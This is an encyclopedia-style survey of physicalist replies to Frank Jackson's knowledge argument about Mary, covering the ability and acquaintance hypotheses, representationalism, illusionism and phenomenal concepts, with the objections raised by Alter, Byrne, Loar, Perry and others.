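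Michael Tye accepted that the abilities are not necessary and proposed a more complicated account in 2000. On this view, a person knows what it is like to see red if she is attending to an experience of red and knows that she is having *this* experience, or if she has Lewis's abilities. The first condition covers the woman staring at something green. But Tye acknowledged that someone who meets this condition knows a fact, so he could no longer answer the knowledge argument by appealing to abilities alone. He had to add that the fact is physical.

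Amy Kind argues that Mary could already imagine seeing red before she left her room, so leaving does not give her that ability. A defender of Lewis might say that Mary gains the ability to imagine red correctly, but Kind objects to this too. Suppose that Mary pictures several colours in her room without knowing which is red. If she then finds out which one is red, she seems to have learned that one of the colours she was picturing is the colour of tomatoes, without becoming any better at picturing colours.

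Gertler thinks that the ability hypothesis gets the explanation backwards. If someone can recognise an experience of red by the way it feels, it is natural to explain this by saying that she knows what seeing red is like, and odd to explain her knowledge by saying that she can recognise the experience. Lewis could reply that this merely sounds odd, as it might sound odd to say that knowing French consists in being able to speak and understand it. We can still sensibly explain how Anna manages to speak to the waiter by saying that she knows French, so explanations of this kind do not show that the knowledge is anything more than the ability.

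### Thoughts with "if" in them

Brian Loar raised a difficulty about language. Looking from a tomato to a lime, Mary can think, "If seeing red is like this, then it is not like that." The words after "if" have to express something that could be true or false. Know-how, such as knowing how to swim, is neither, so it can't fill that place. So when Mary thinks that seeing red is like this, she seems to have a belief, and if it is true and she has good reason for it, it seems to be knowledge of a fact.

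Ordinary ways of talking support Loar. Someone who knows what time the train leaves knows the answer to a question, and someone who knows what it is like to see red seems to as well. But it also seems that she must have seen red to know this. Cath explores the tension between these two ideas in *Knowing What It Is Like*. The ability hypothesis explains the second idea better than the first, because a lecture can usually convey the answer to a question but cannot always give people an ability.

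A supporter of Lewis can accept that Mary has new thoughts. Janet Levin pointed out that when someone shows you an unfamiliar colour, you find out how similar it is to other colours. Tye answered that the ability hypothesis allows for this, provided you could also have learned these facts another way. The same answer might work for Loar's sentence. Mary learned from her lectures that experiences of red differ from experiences of green, so her conditional thought may only repeat this. But she could not have thought it in this form while in the room, and her abilities do not fully explain why the new form seems so informative. Jackson's 2025 version has an advantage here because it allows that recognising an experience produces a belief.

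Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson made a more general objection in 2001, arguing that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of factual knowledge. If you know how to ride a bicycle, there is some way of riding that you know is a way for you to ride. You also have to know this in a practical way, since someone could point to a cyclist and truthfully tell you that you could ride like that, and you might still fall off. On this account, when Mary becomes able to imagine red, she comes to know that a certain way is a way for her to imagine red. Lewis's contrast between knowing how and knowing that would then disappear.

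Cath replied that Lewis's supporters can accept this. Perhaps Mary already knew from her lectures that a certain way is a way to imagine red, but only theoretically. When she leaves the room, she comes to know the same fact practically, which puts her in a new state of knowledge without teaching her a new fact. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, also thinks that Lewis can answer the objection.

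Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, observes that nearly everyone takes Lewis to deny that knowing what an experience is like involves any factual knowledge. Lewis did write that it is not the possession of any kind of information. But he used that word unusually, and if information is what rules out possibilities, a person could gain factual knowledge, in the ordinary sense, without gaining any information. The only question that would matter to Lewis then is whether Mary can rule out a possibility that the physical facts left open, not whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. This reading makes the ability hypothesis easier to defend, but it also brings the hypothesis much closer to the view that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way.

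### Getting to know a quality

Conee did not think that Mary learns a fact or gains an ability. He thought there was another kind of knowledge, which a person has when she is familiar with something in the most direct way possible. For a quality such as the phenomenal character of seeing red, the most direct way is to experience it. His answer to the knowledge argument has three steps:

1. The phenomenal character of seeing red is a physical property of certain experiences.
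2. Mary can know every fact about this property while she is in her room, including which experiences have it.
3. When she leaves, she becomes acquainted with the property, but she does not learn any new fact about it.

Tye adopted this answer in 2009 after abandoning his earlier one. It fits the difficult cases better than the ability hypothesis does. The woman staring at something green is acquainted with green, even though she cannot imagine it. Martha is not acquainted with cherry red until she pictures it, assuming that picturing a colour is enough for acquaintance.

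But the word "acquaintance" can mean an experience or a kind of knowledge. If it means an experience, Conee has only said that Mary sees red for the first time, which nobody denies. If it means a kind of knowledge, he needs to show that this knowledge doesn't include any facts. The usual comparison with visiting a city doesn't show this. A person who has read every guidebook to Venice will still find out on arrival how the canals smell and how the light looks on the water. Mary seems to find out the same sort of thing about tomatoes, so someone who thinks she learns facts will think the visitor does too.

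Alter accepts that a person has to experience a quality to become acquainted with it, but argues that acquaintance lets her know something new. Once Mary is acquainted with the quality, she can know, in a sense she could not before, that other people's experiences have it. Conee would say that she already knew this, but to defend that reply he would have to explain why she seems to be finding it out.

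Gertler objects that a physicalist cannot explain why experiencing a quality should be the most direct way to know it. People do not usually become familiar with their physical properties just by having them. Someone can have type O blood all her life without being acquainted with it. If the phenomenal character of seeing red is a physical property of the brain, it is unclear why having it should make a person familiar with it. A dualist can say that qualia are special in this respect. A physicalist might answer that the brain monitors some of its own states but does not monitor blood type. This would explain why Mary can detect the property, but a monitoring device can detect a property without being familiar with it in the way Conee has in mind.

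Jackson thinks the feeling of acquaintance is part of the illusion. He told Sobrado that people looking at the Müller-Lyer lines recognise that their visual system is representing two lines of different lengths. It seems to them that they are directly acquainted with two such lines, but there are none. In the same way, when Mary recognises how her experience is representing a tomato, it seems to her that she is directly acquainted with a special surface quality. The comparison shows that people can feel acquainted with something that is not there. It does not settle whether Mary is acquainted with her own experience, because the lines, unlike her experience, are outside the viewer.

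### Marianna again

Nida-Rümelin's Marianna is a problem for both hypotheses. Before she sees the sky, she is already acquainted with blue and can recognise, remember and imagine it, but she does not know which of her slides has the colour the sky has for other people. So she must learn something else when she goes outside.

Lewis and Conee can reply that Mary had already learned from books that the sky looks blue to people. She didn't know which of the slides was the blue one, but she could have found out by looking at them while in a brain scanner and comparing the results with her textbooks, which doesn't require anything non-physical. But she would then learn that *this* experience is the one her textbooks call an experience of blue, and that can be true or false. So even if Mary gains abilities and acquaintance when she leaves her room, a physicalist also has to explain how she comes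 to connect her new experience with the facts she learned inside it.

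## Does representationalism remove the problem or restate it?

If Jackson is right, seeing red is a way of representing things. But people who see red really are in a state that represents things that way, and Mary in her room has never been in one. His critics ask whether she could work out what being in such a state is like before she sees red. If she could not, representationalism only restates the problem for physicalists.

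### Running the argument again

Torin Alter, who defends the knowledge argument, raised this objection in 2003 and returned to it in *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?* (2007) and in his book *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023). He is willing to suppose that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents things. Even then, he wrote in a passage that Closer to Truth quotes, a physicalist has to answer a new version of the challenge about Mary, "which inherits the difficulty of the original". In outline:

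1. Seeing red is representing something as red in the way distinctive of vision.
2. While she is in her room, Mary knows every physical fact, including every physical fact about how brains represent things.
3. She cannot deduce from these facts what it is like to represent something as red in that way.
4. If physicalism is true, she could deduce it.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Jackson accepts the first and fourth steps, and the second is part of the thought experiment, so he has to reject the third. He thinks people confuse a property that Mary's experience represents with a property that something actually has, and that this confusion leads them to believe she could not make the deduction.

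Byrne argues that this explanation does not cover everything Mary might learn. Suppose that nothing is red. Mary would then be mistaken to conclude from her experience that she has found a red thing. But her experience would still represent redness, just as a child can believe in fairies even though there are none. So Mary can say she has learned that her experience represents this striking feature. She may be wrong to call this a discovery, but she has not confused the two kinds of property, since representing redness is a property her experience has.

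Jackson's 1998 explanation, that people are misled by how quickly sensory experience provides information, has a similar weakness. William Robinson argued that it does not adequately explain the intuition away. One reason to agree is that a person can accept everything Jackson says about speed and still wonder whether Mary could know what it is like to get information that way.

Jackson has another argument against the third step. He thinks that on any likely theory of representation, someone could deduce from the physical facts that a person is representing something as red. He did not contest the fourth step in his 2024 reply to Alter, so the dispute depends on whether Mary could deduce everything about this way of representing things, including what it is like.

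### What an experience represents, and how

*Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that representing redness is not enough to make anything look red. It gives the examples of saying "red" aloud, signaling the word with flags and writing "rouge" on a blackboard, which all represent redness without making anything look red. For that, the representation has to be visual. So a representationalist has to describe both the content of an experience, which is how it represents the world as being, and its manner of representing that content.

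Representationalists describe the manner of representation in different ways. Tye requires that the representation not depend on the person's concepts and that it be "poised", or ready to influence her beliefs and desires. William Lycan appeals to the state's role in a person's mental life, and Jackson to his five features. All three hope to describe the manner in terms that a physicalist can accept.

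Chalmers agrees that experiences represent, and that their sensory qualities are a matter of how they represent. But he thinks they do this in a special phenomenal manner, which no account of what the states do can capture. A dualist can therefore accept representationalism. Jackson observes that when we attend to our experiences of tomatoes, we find only the tomatoes' apparent qualities. This does not count against Chalmers, because it concerns what experiences represent, while his claim is about how they represent it.

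On Jackson's later view, Mary already knows about the property that her new experience represents, because she can calculate a tomato's colour from the light it reflects. She also knows that people can represent this property by seeing it. But she has never represented it in that manner herself, and the manner cannot be an illusion in the way that redness might be. Even if nothing has the colour that an experience represents, the experience really does represent it in that manner.

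### Could a state have all five features and no feel?

Jackson tried to describe the manner of representation in physical terms by listing five features. He held that a state must feel like something if it represents many properties inseparably and immediately, represents them as affecting us, and influences belief in the right way. One way to test this claim is to look for a state that has all five features but does not feel like anything.

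The tennis player in Jackson's conversation with Sobrado may be an example. Experiences she is not aware of guide her to a drop shot. They presumably represent the ball's size, position and movement all together, and represent it as coming towards her. If they also affect her beliefs in the usual way, they have all five features, yet it is doubtful that there is anything it is like for her to have them. Jackson could answer that they guide her arm without affecting her beliefs in the right way. But by 2025 he also required a person to recognise how her experience is representing things.

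For Jackson, recognising this is a way of believing it, so the new condition adds a second representation, of the experience itself. We can then ask again whether someone could have a state with the five features, and directly form the right belief about it, without it being like anything to have that state. Those who think there could be creatures physically just like us but without consciousness will say yes, since such creatures would have all the same representations as we do if representation is a physical matter.

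Jackson has to explain why it is not really possible for a state to have every feature on his list and feel like nothing. He told Sobrado that a car piston does nothing very interesting lying on the ground, but does something important in a working engine. He thinks brain states similarly become mental states when they are put together in the right way. But someone who understands how an engine's parts push one another can see why the shaft has to turn, so she cannot suppose that the parts all move in just the same way while the shaft stays still. People who understand Jackson's list, however, seem able to suppose that a state has all those features and feels like nothing.

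Jackson's critics also need to say what such a state would lack. If they mention the vivid redness, Jackson can reply that this is how the tomato looks, and the state already represents the tomato as looking that way. If they say that it lacks the feel, they have only repeated their claim that the features are not sufficient. They can answer that we should expect this if what an experience is like cannot be put into other terms, but then they are relying on the knowledge intuition, which Jackson thinks is mistaken.

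Neither side can easily persuade the other, but this is a bigger problem for Jackson, because he had said that a physicalist must help us see how someone could deduce the nature of colour experience. His list of five features goes some way towards this, since it explains why seeing a tomato differs from reading about one. But seeing red and seeing green both have the five features, so the difference between them must come from their content. Mary knows from looking at grey things what it is like to be in a state with the five features, and she knows from her books which property tomatoes have. It is hard to see how she could combine the two to find out what seeing red is like.

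### Moving the redness to the tomato

Someone who accepts that redness belongs to tomatoes, if it belongs to anything, can give another version of the knowledge argument. Most people think tomatoes really are red, so Byrne asks why we shouldn't say that Mary learns they have a striking property her lectures left out. Physicalism would then be false because tomatoes have non-physical colours, whether or not experiences have non-physical qualia.

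Jackson replied to tub-thumping dualists that a physicalist can deny that anything has a non-physical property. Byrne asked, "Why isn't the physicalist the one who's thumping the tub?" He thought it at least as natural to insist that tomatoes are red as to insist that everything is physical. Byrne expected Jackson to argue that a non-physical property of tomatoes would have no effects, so nobody could find out about it by looking. But that argument works only if physical events have only physical causes, which some dualists deny.

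In *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, Howard Robinson (2016) argues that the knowledge argument leads to epiphenomenalism only for someone who believes that the physical world is causally closed, and that nobody has to believe this. He also examines the forms that Jackson's representationalism might take and concludes that none of them helps a physicalist.

In an earlier version of the essay, which Edward Feser quotes in a blog post, Robinson argued that physics gives only the form and structure of the world, and that only experience reveals its qualities, such as the redness Mary has never seen. If we also left out everything that hearing, touch and the other senses reveal, he thought, our conception of the physical world would have no content. He therefore thinks it is misleading to suppose, as philosophers often do, that physicalism has explained nearly the whole universe and has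 trouble only with a few features of conscious minds. If he is right, it doesn't help physicalists to treat redness as a property of the tomato rather than of Mary's experience, because a physical description of the tomato leaves it out too.

This objection seems to apply to Jackson's later account of colour, on which Mary can calculate a tomato's position in the space of colours. Robinson could reply that she then knows how red relates to other colours, but not what any colour except black, white and grey is like. Similarly, a deaf person might know exactly where a note comes in a scale without knowing how it sounds.

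Jackson thinks the appearance of a further quality is an illusion. He told Sobrado that when we recognise a position by looking, we seem to be aware of a quality that has to be in that position. Pink looks as if it must be between red and white, and yellow as if it must be lighter than brown. Jackson's account explains why colours and their relations seem inseparable, but Robinson could explain this equally well by saying that colours resemble and differ from one another because of what each one is like.

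*Primitive colours in a physical world* (Synthese, 2025) considers the consequences of colour primitivism, the view that colours are what they appear to be, simple qualities of things in the world. The knowledge argument seems to support this view, because Mary could know about every underlying physical property of a tomato and still not know about its colour. But the article adds that the argument also threatens to show that primitivism is incompatible with even a fairly minimal physicalism. Jackson avoids this problem by denying that colours are simple, so although he now says that tomatoes are red, he has to say that their redness is less simple than it looks.

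### Is representation any easier to explain?

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain how a physical brain gives rise to experience. In *Representationalism About Consciousness*, Pautz (2020) writes that if we accept representationalism, the problem becomes "a special case of the hard problem of representation", which is to explain how anything in a brain can represent something else. This is an advance if representation is easier to explain than experience. It may be, since Jackson's fuel gauge represents the level of fuel in a tank, and nobody thinks the gauge has anything non-physical inside it.

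But the comparison with the gauge concerns content. Jackson relies on theories of representation that are meant to explain why a state represents red instead of green. They do not explain why there is something it is like to represent red visually, since the same kind of theory applies to the gauge. Jackson needs his five features to explain that. Even if Mary could deduce what every brain state represents, she might still be unable to deduce what it is like to be in any of them.

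Feser doubts that anyone can explain even the content in physical terms. He adds that representationalism is only a variation on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Jackson had thought that functionalism could not answer the knowledge argument, so Feser does not see why representationalism should do better. Feser's description of representationalism fits Jackson's present view quite well. Jackson told Sobrado that mental states are brain states that play the right functional roles, and that these roles very often make them represent things.

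In 1982, Jackson already included functional roles in what Mary knows, and he thought she still could not work out what seeing red is like. He now believes she could deduce it from much the same facts. His new idea is that people misunderstand what she would have to deduce, because they look for a special redness belonging to the experience. Feser's comparison does not show that this idea is wrong, but it does mean that much of Jackson's new position depends on it.

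John Searle and Charles Siewert have argued that representing the world depends on being conscious. If they are right, we can't explain consciousness in terms of representation, because an account of representation would have to mention consciousness. Someone could still believe that every experience consists in representing things in some way, but she would not have explained experience in physical terms.

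Byrne also questions Jackson's argument that Mary probably does not learn a fact because a physical theory of representation will probably succeed. No such theory is complete, and it seems obvious to most people that Mary learns something, so Byrne asks why we should give up the obvious judgment instead of the unfinished theory. Chalmers accepts that experiences represent and gives up the physical theory. Jackson gives up the judgment because he believes that science and the argument about causes strongly support physicalism. Representationalism is a promising account of where the knowledge argument goes wrong for someone who shares that belief, but it gives someone who is undecided little reason to think that the argument goes wrong.

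*Jackson's change of mind* (Van Gulick 2009) discusses Jackson's representationalism together with his belief that physicalists must think the facts about experience can be deduced. Byrne lists Van Gulick among the physicalists who reject that belief. These physicalists can answer Alter more easily than Jackson can. They can accept that seeing red is a way of representing things, and that Mary cannot deduce what it is like, while denying that physicalism requires her to. Lycan, a representationalist, takes this kind of position. Jackson rejects this answer for the same reasons he rejected a posteriori physicalism before he mentioned representation.

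### Feelings that seem to represent nothing

Alter argues that the problem remains even if representationalism is true. Other critics argue that representationalism is false, because two experiences can feel different without representing anything different, or because some feelings do not seem to represent anything.

A person can wake up anxious without being anxious about anything. A representationalist can answer that her mood represents the world in general as threatening, or that it represents changes in her own body, such as a racing heart. Both answers are plausible for some moods, but a person can believe that the world is threatening, or read on a monitor that her heart is racing, without feeling anxious. So the representationalist must add that the mood represents these things in a special way, and it is not clear that moods have all the features on Jackson's list. Anxiety, for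 example, does not seem to represent shapes and places together as vision does.

A pang of regret raises a similar problem. Someone may calmly judge that she should have visited her grandmother, and later feel a pang about it, although her opinion has not changed. Perhaps the pang also represents a tightness in her chest. This would give it content that the calm judgment lacked, but a person with a chest infection may feel the same tightness without any regret. The representationalist might say that the pang combines the tightness with the thought about her grandmother. That leaves open whether having both at once is enough, or whether they have to be connected in a way that is itself felt.

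Phantom limb pain makes it easier to defend the view that pain represents something. Some people who have lost a leg feel pain where the leg would have been. Jackson pointed out to Sobrado that nobody thinks there is a pain in that empty space. It is much more natural to say that the person's experience represents something as wrong with a leg that is no longer there.

The unpleasantness of pain, which Jackson conceded may be part of how it feels, is harder to explain. On one popular view, a sensation is unpleasant because the person who has it wants it to stop. Kinakin argues in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)* that a representationalist cannot accept this explanation. If we attend to a pain in the foot and find only the foot's apparent condition, there seems to be no separate sensation to want to stop. A representationalist might instead say that pain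 represents damage to the foot as bad for its owner. But someone can learn from an X-ray report that her foot is damaged, and that this is bad for her, without feeling pain. As with moods, the difference has to come from the manner of representing.

These cases do not show that Jackson was wrong about colour, since experiences of colour might consist in representing things even if moods do not. But a scientist could grow up without ever feeling pain, learn every physical fact about it and then feel it for the first time. Representationalism cannot answer a knowledge argument about her unless it can explain how pain feels.

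Inverted colours challenge Jackson's view of vision more directly. Suppose Ann and Bob both call tomatoes red and limes green, but tomatoes look to Bob the way limes look to Ann. If an experience represents whatever colour normally causes it, both their experiences of tomatoes represent red. Those experiences would then have the same content but feel different. Even a physicalist could think this possible, because Ann and Bob might have different brains.

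A representationalist can reply that such a difference would be noticeable. Yellow is lighter than brown, so if Bob's experiences of yellow and brown were swapped, he would disagree with Ann about which was lighter. This reply works less well for red and green, which could perhaps be swapped without disturbing as many relations between colours.

Sydney Shoemaker suggested that an experience of colour represents a thing as disposed to cause experiences of that same type. On this view, Ann and Bob represent tomatoes as having different properties, because tomatoes cause different types of experience in them. The philosopher Joseph Levine pointed out a circle here, since Shoemaker explains what an experience is like by the property it represents, and describes that property by mentioning experiences of that kind. Levine did not think the circle was vicious. But Shoemaker's view would not help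 Jackson, because Mary would have to know what type of experience tomatoes cause in people before she could know what those experiences represent.

Ned Block described a case in which content changes and the feel apparently does not. On Inverted Earth, everything has the opposite colour from its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow. A traveller arrives with lenses in his eyes that reverse the colours again, so the sky looks just as it did at home. After many years there, his experience of the sky regularly varies with yellow things, and one might expect it to represent yellow, yet he has noticed no change. Dretske and Tye answer that what a sensory state represents depends partly on what it is supposed to indicate. If evolution gave the traveller's visual states the function of indicating blue, moving to another planet need not change their content.

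### How close is Jackson to illusionism?

Illusionists believe that experiences do not have phenomenal properties, and that people think otherwise because they systematically misrepresent their own minds. Jackson told Sobrado that he might sound a bit like an illusionist in the way Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish are, and that this was "no bad thing in my book". He agrees with them that when people describe what their experiences are like, they often attribute properties to those experiences that they do not have.

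But Jackson still holds that there is something it is like to see a lemon as yellow, and he told Sobrado that he is not an eliminativist about it. He recalled Dennett's remark that critics of such views "wonder where the yellow went", but on Jackson's view the yellow was never in the experience.

Sobrado was not satisfied, and suggested that many people would accuse both illusionists and representationalists of changing what counts as solving the problem, since there is still an experience to explain, whatever we call it. Jackson replied that representationalism dissolves the explanatory gap, the apparent lack of an explanation for why a given brain state feels the way it does.

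The disagreement between Jackson and the illusionists may be partly verbal. If "what it is like" means something beyond how experiences represent things and our recognition of this, Jackson agrees with them that there is no such thing. If it means only what a person describes when she says how a lemon looks to her, illusionists can accept that she is describing something real. But the disagreement still affects how each side can respond to Alter's question of whether Mary could have worked out in her room what it is like to see red. Illusionists can reject the question, because they think there is no phenomenal property for Mary to deduce. They have to explain only why she will think that she has found one. Jackson cannot avoid the question, because he accepts that there is something it is like to see red and that Mary will come to know what it is like.

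## Could Mary learn an old fact under a new concept?

Many physicalists accept that Mary could not have worked out in her room what it is like to see red, and that she gains factual knowledge when she leaves. They think she already knew the fact she learns, but could think about it only in physical terms. Seeing red gives her a new kind of concept, a phenomenal concept, under which the old fact seems new to her. Stoljar named this answer the phenomenal concept strategy.

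Jackson never adopted the view that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. After he turned against the knowledge argument, he still believed that a physicalist must say Mary could deduce what red is like, and in "Physicalism and the A Priori" he called the idea of phenomenal concepts "an unattractive one". He argued that we have concepts so that we can think that things are a certain way. Students who acquire the concept of a carbon sink, for example, learn what it takes for something to be a carbon sink. But a person could supposedly have a phenomenal concept without knowing what it takes for something to fall under it. Defenders of the view have to explain how a concept could be like that, and they have given several explanations.

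### One fact, two ways of knowing it

Someone may know that the morning star is a planet and not know that the evening star is one. Both are Venus, so the same fact makes both thoughts true, but the person thinks of Venus in two ways, which philosophers call modes of presentation.

The person in this example also lacks the ordinary information that the body she sees in the morning is the one she sees in the evening. Mary, however, already has all the ordinary physical information. If her new concept picked out the experience of red by some further property, as "the evening star" picks out Venus by when it is visible, a physicalist would have to show that she already knew about that property too.

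Mary may be more like John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. A complete list of where everyone is would not give him the thought "I am in Amsterdam" unless he could tell which person on the list he was. Defenders of the strategy think that, similarly, even complete lectures could not give Mary a certain way of thinking about experiences.

Horgan's *Jackson on physical information and qualia* (1984) was one of the first replies to Jackson along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan argued that "physical information" can mean either what belongs to or follows from an adequate physical theory, or any information that is in fact about physical things and their physical properties, however someone expresses it. Mary has all the physical information in the first sense, because she knows the whole theory. When she looks at the sky and thinks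 that seeing blue has *that* property, her thought is not part of the theory, but if the property is physical, the information is still physical in the second sense. So Jackson could not conclude that she learns about something non-physical just because her lectures did not include her new thought.

Later versions of the strategy differ in detail, but the encyclopedia finds these claims in most of them:

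1. The phenomenal character of an experience is a physical property of it.
2. To know what an experience is like, a person needs a phenomenal concept of its character.
3. Someone could fully describe, in broadly physical terms, what it is to have such a concept.
4. A person can have the concept only if she has, or has had, an experience of that kind.
5. When Mary leaves her room, she gains knowledge under phenomenal concepts, but the facts she comes to know are physical facts that she already knew under other concepts.

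On this view, Mary cannot work out from the physical facts what seeing colour is like, but the world is still entirely physical. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* attributes this position to Brian Loar and Michael Tye, and contrasts them with Dennett and Lewis, who deny even that there is a gap in knowledge.

A physicalist can accept all this and still agree with Jackson about what experience is. Tye and William Lycan both combined the strategy with representationalism. Lycan suggested that when Mary first sees blue, she forms an inner representation of her own state, using something like a word in a private mental language. Nobody else could use a word with the same role to refer to that state of hers, so no English expression means the same. This would explain why her lecturers could not tell her what she was missing. Tye went further, claiming that the character of seeing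 blue has a physical nature, but that nobody fully understands that nature without thinking of it under a phenomenal concept. This fits the intuition that Mary's understanding was incomplete, but it is an odd claim for a physicalist, because a physical description would seem to be the best way to understand something physical.

The claim that a person must have an experience to get the concept of it is true only of people as they happen to be. Balog (2009), in *Phenomenal Concepts*, retells Dennett's story of a copy of Mary who comes into existence by chance, exactly like Mary after she has tasted a lemon. The copy has never tasted anything, but she seems able to recall the taste of lemon and compare it with other tastes, so she seems to have the concept. Jackson had made a similar point in 1998 about false memory traces. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, accepts that creatures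 could be born able to think about red in this way. He points out that if people were like that, Mary would already know in her room what red is like, and physicalists would have nothing to explain.

### What Marianna gains from the slides

When Mary sees her first tomato, she acquires a concept and uses it to learn something at the same time. Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, who sees coloured slides before she sees the sky, takes these two steps separately.

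Even before she sees any colours, Marianna can believe that the sky looks blue to people, because her friends have told her so. When she looks at the slides, she forms phenomenal concepts of the experiences they give her, and she can ask which of these experiences people have when they look at the sky. Suppose she guesses that it is the one the red slide gives her. She then believes in one sense that the sky looks blue to people, and in another sense that it looks red. Nida-Rümelin calls the belief that uses a phenomenal concept a phenomenal belief. Marianna's phenomenal belief is false, and she corrects it when she sees the sky.

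A defender of the strategy can describe all this without mentioning any non-physical facts. Marianna knew from the start which physical type of experience the sky produces in people. The slides gave her a new way of thinking about that type. When she saw the sky, she discovered that her old and new concepts referred to the same type.

Marianna's story also shows that lacking a concept cannot fully explain Mary's ignorance. If it could, Marianna could have worked out the answer as soon as she had seen the slides, since by then she had both concepts. She could not, because she had no way to discover by reasoning that they were concepts of the same experience. A physicalist therefore has to explain both why people cannot acquire phenomenal concepts from lectures and why someone who has acquired them cannot connect them with physical concepts by reasoning alone. Tye remarks in *A Theory of Phenomenal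 Concepts* that philosophers widely agree on appealing to phenomenal concepts but do not agree at all about what they are.

### Loar's recognitional concepts

Balog regards Loar's "Phenomenal States" as the classic source of the strategy. In *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, Polcyn (2007) explains that Loar set out to find a hidden assumption in Jackson's argument.

If you know that a bottle contains CH3CH2OH and then find out that it contains alcohol, your two concepts pick out the same substance. But you think of alcohol as the intoxicating component of beer and wine, so you have learned that the substance has a further property. We seem to think of an experience of red directly, as feeling the way it does, and not as whatever has some further property. If Mary's new concept and one of her old ones both picked out the same property directly, there would be no further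 property for her to discover, and it would be hard to see how she could learn anything. Loar thought that this was why Jackson concluded that she learns about something new.

The assumption Loar found is that if two concepts of the same property are not connected a priori, at least one of them must pick out the property by a contingent feature. He called this the semantic premise and rejected it. He argued that whether we can connect two concepts by reasoning is a fact about the concepts, so we should be able to explain it by how we use them, without supposing that they involve different properties.

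He proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional concepts, which we use to think of something as "one of that kind" because we can recognise the kind when we come across it. A person can recognise a cramp by how it feels and also know from an anatomy book what a muscle contraction is, without realising that a cramp is a muscle contraction. Livingston makes the general point in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance* that someone can recognise a type of thing without realising that a physical concept picks out the same type. For Loar, the phenomenal concept of blue refers to a physical property because that property triggers the concept. On this view, Marianna's ignorance is unsurprising, because she uses one concept to theorise and the other to recognise.

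The cramp example does not show that the semantic premise is false, because the way a cramp feels is a further property of the muscle contraction. Loar agrees that there are two properties, but argues that the difference in how we use the concepts would be enough to keep the concepts distinct. Polcyn replies that we do not understand how two concepts could pick out the same property directly without anyone being able to tell by reasoning that it is the same. Loar's view is consistent, but it would be easier to accept if he had an example in which nobody disputes that both concepts refer directly.

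Being able to recognise a state also seems insufficient for having a phenomenal concept of it. Balog observes that a woman's brain could be wired so that she recognises a man's brain states. If those states were pains, she would have a recognitional concept of his pain, but she would not think about it as he does. Tye, who held a view like Loar's, added that the concept must play the right role in a person's thinking, but he did not think anyone could specify that role in advance without using phenomenal terms.

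Papineau objects on different grounds that if a concept refers to whatever its owner would recognise as falling under it, the owner can never misapply it. But a birdwatcher can think about a particular bird in her garden and mistake another bird for it.

Jackson agreed that recognition matters. The aroma of coffee is very hard to describe, but you can easily press a button whenever you smell it. He denied that this makes the concept opaque, and gave the example of people who cannot see motion. They know that a moving thing is in different places at different times, but they lack an experience that the rest of us have and cannot convey to them in words. Even so, when we see something as moving, we know what it takes for it to be moving. Jackson concluded that we can recognise an experience and be unable to convey it without having a concept whose reference is hidden from us. A follower of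 Loar could answer that Jackson has described the concept of motion, a property of balls and cars, and that people who cannot see motion still lack a concept of what seeing it is like. Jackson allowed that seeing colour, unlike seeing motion, seems to make us aware of a new sort of property.

### Perry's demonstratives

John Perry compares Mary's discovery with learning that today is Sunday. You may have known for months that the 14th is a Sunday and still be surprised to find that it is Sunday *today*. Words such as "today", "I" and "this" refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. When Mary sees the sky and thinks "so seeing blue is like *this*", Perry takes "this" to refer to a physical property of her experience. She could not have had that thought in her room because she had no such experience to refer to. But the thought is true only because experiences of blue have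 that property, and she already knew that they do.

This account involves nothing mysterious, because every physicalist has to allow for thoughts about "here" and "now". It also explains why Mary could not get the thought from her lectures, just as you cannot work out from a calendar what day it is unless you already know the date.

But when you point at a table and think "this table", the table is also given to you in some way, perhaps as the one on your left. It is hard to say how Mary's experience is given to her. If it is given by how it feels, Perry's account relies on what it was supposed to explain. If it is given merely as "the kind of experience I am having now", the thought seems to contain too little to count as knowing what the experience is like. Chalmers notes that I can point to my current experience and conceive of it as having a different character, which suggests that pointing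 to an experience is different from knowing what it is like.

Levin thinks physicalists should not worry about this. As Balog reports her view, the concept simply points to the quality, and the feeling that the quality must somehow be present to us is one of the intuitions physicalists have already explained away. *What is a Phenomenal Concept?* explains the attraction of this approach. If a concept refers directly to a property we discriminate in introspection, no further property comes in between, so the question of whether such a property is physical does not arise.

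Robert Stalnaker used Marianna's two steps to argue that Perry had explained the wrong one. Learning that today is Sunday is like Marianna's discovery that the sky gives people *this* experience. She already had both concepts and needed only to connect them. Stalnaker thought the puzzling step comes earlier, when she learns from the slides what seeing blue is like.

Stalnaker proposed that what Mary learns at that point is inseparable from her situation. He imagined a bomb disposal expert who points at the ground and warns that a bomb is buried *there* and will explode within five minutes unless someone defuses it *now*. In his view, someone elsewhere could not know what the expert knows, even if he had the coordinates and the time of the explosion. Stoljar replied that someone elsewhere could not even have the expert's thought, whereas Mary in her room can wonder whether what she later learns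 is true. That reply depends on what Mary can wonder about. She can wonder what red is like, but Byrne used the monkey who lacks the concept of a symmetry group to argue that Mary may be unable to consider the answer.

### Thoughts that contain experiences

Recognitional and demonstrative accounts both treat an experience and the thought about it as separate things, one of which causes or guides the other. Balog thinks this puts them too far apart. If my pain and my thought "this is pain" were separate events, I could have that thought in the direct way people do when they attend to their own pain, yet not be in pain, which seems inconceivable to her. Quotational accounts develop Loar's suggestion that the experience itself is somehow part of the way we think about it.

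Papineau proposed in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) that a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: —", with the gap filled by an actual experience or one that the thinker recreates in imagination. The concept includes an experience much as a written sentence about the word "zymurgy" includes that word in quotation marks. Balog defends a similar account. This kind of account explains why Mary could not have the concept in her room, since she had nothing to put in the gap. It also explains why a person who thinks about her present pain in this way cannot be wrong about whether she is in pain, because she could not have had that thought without the pain.

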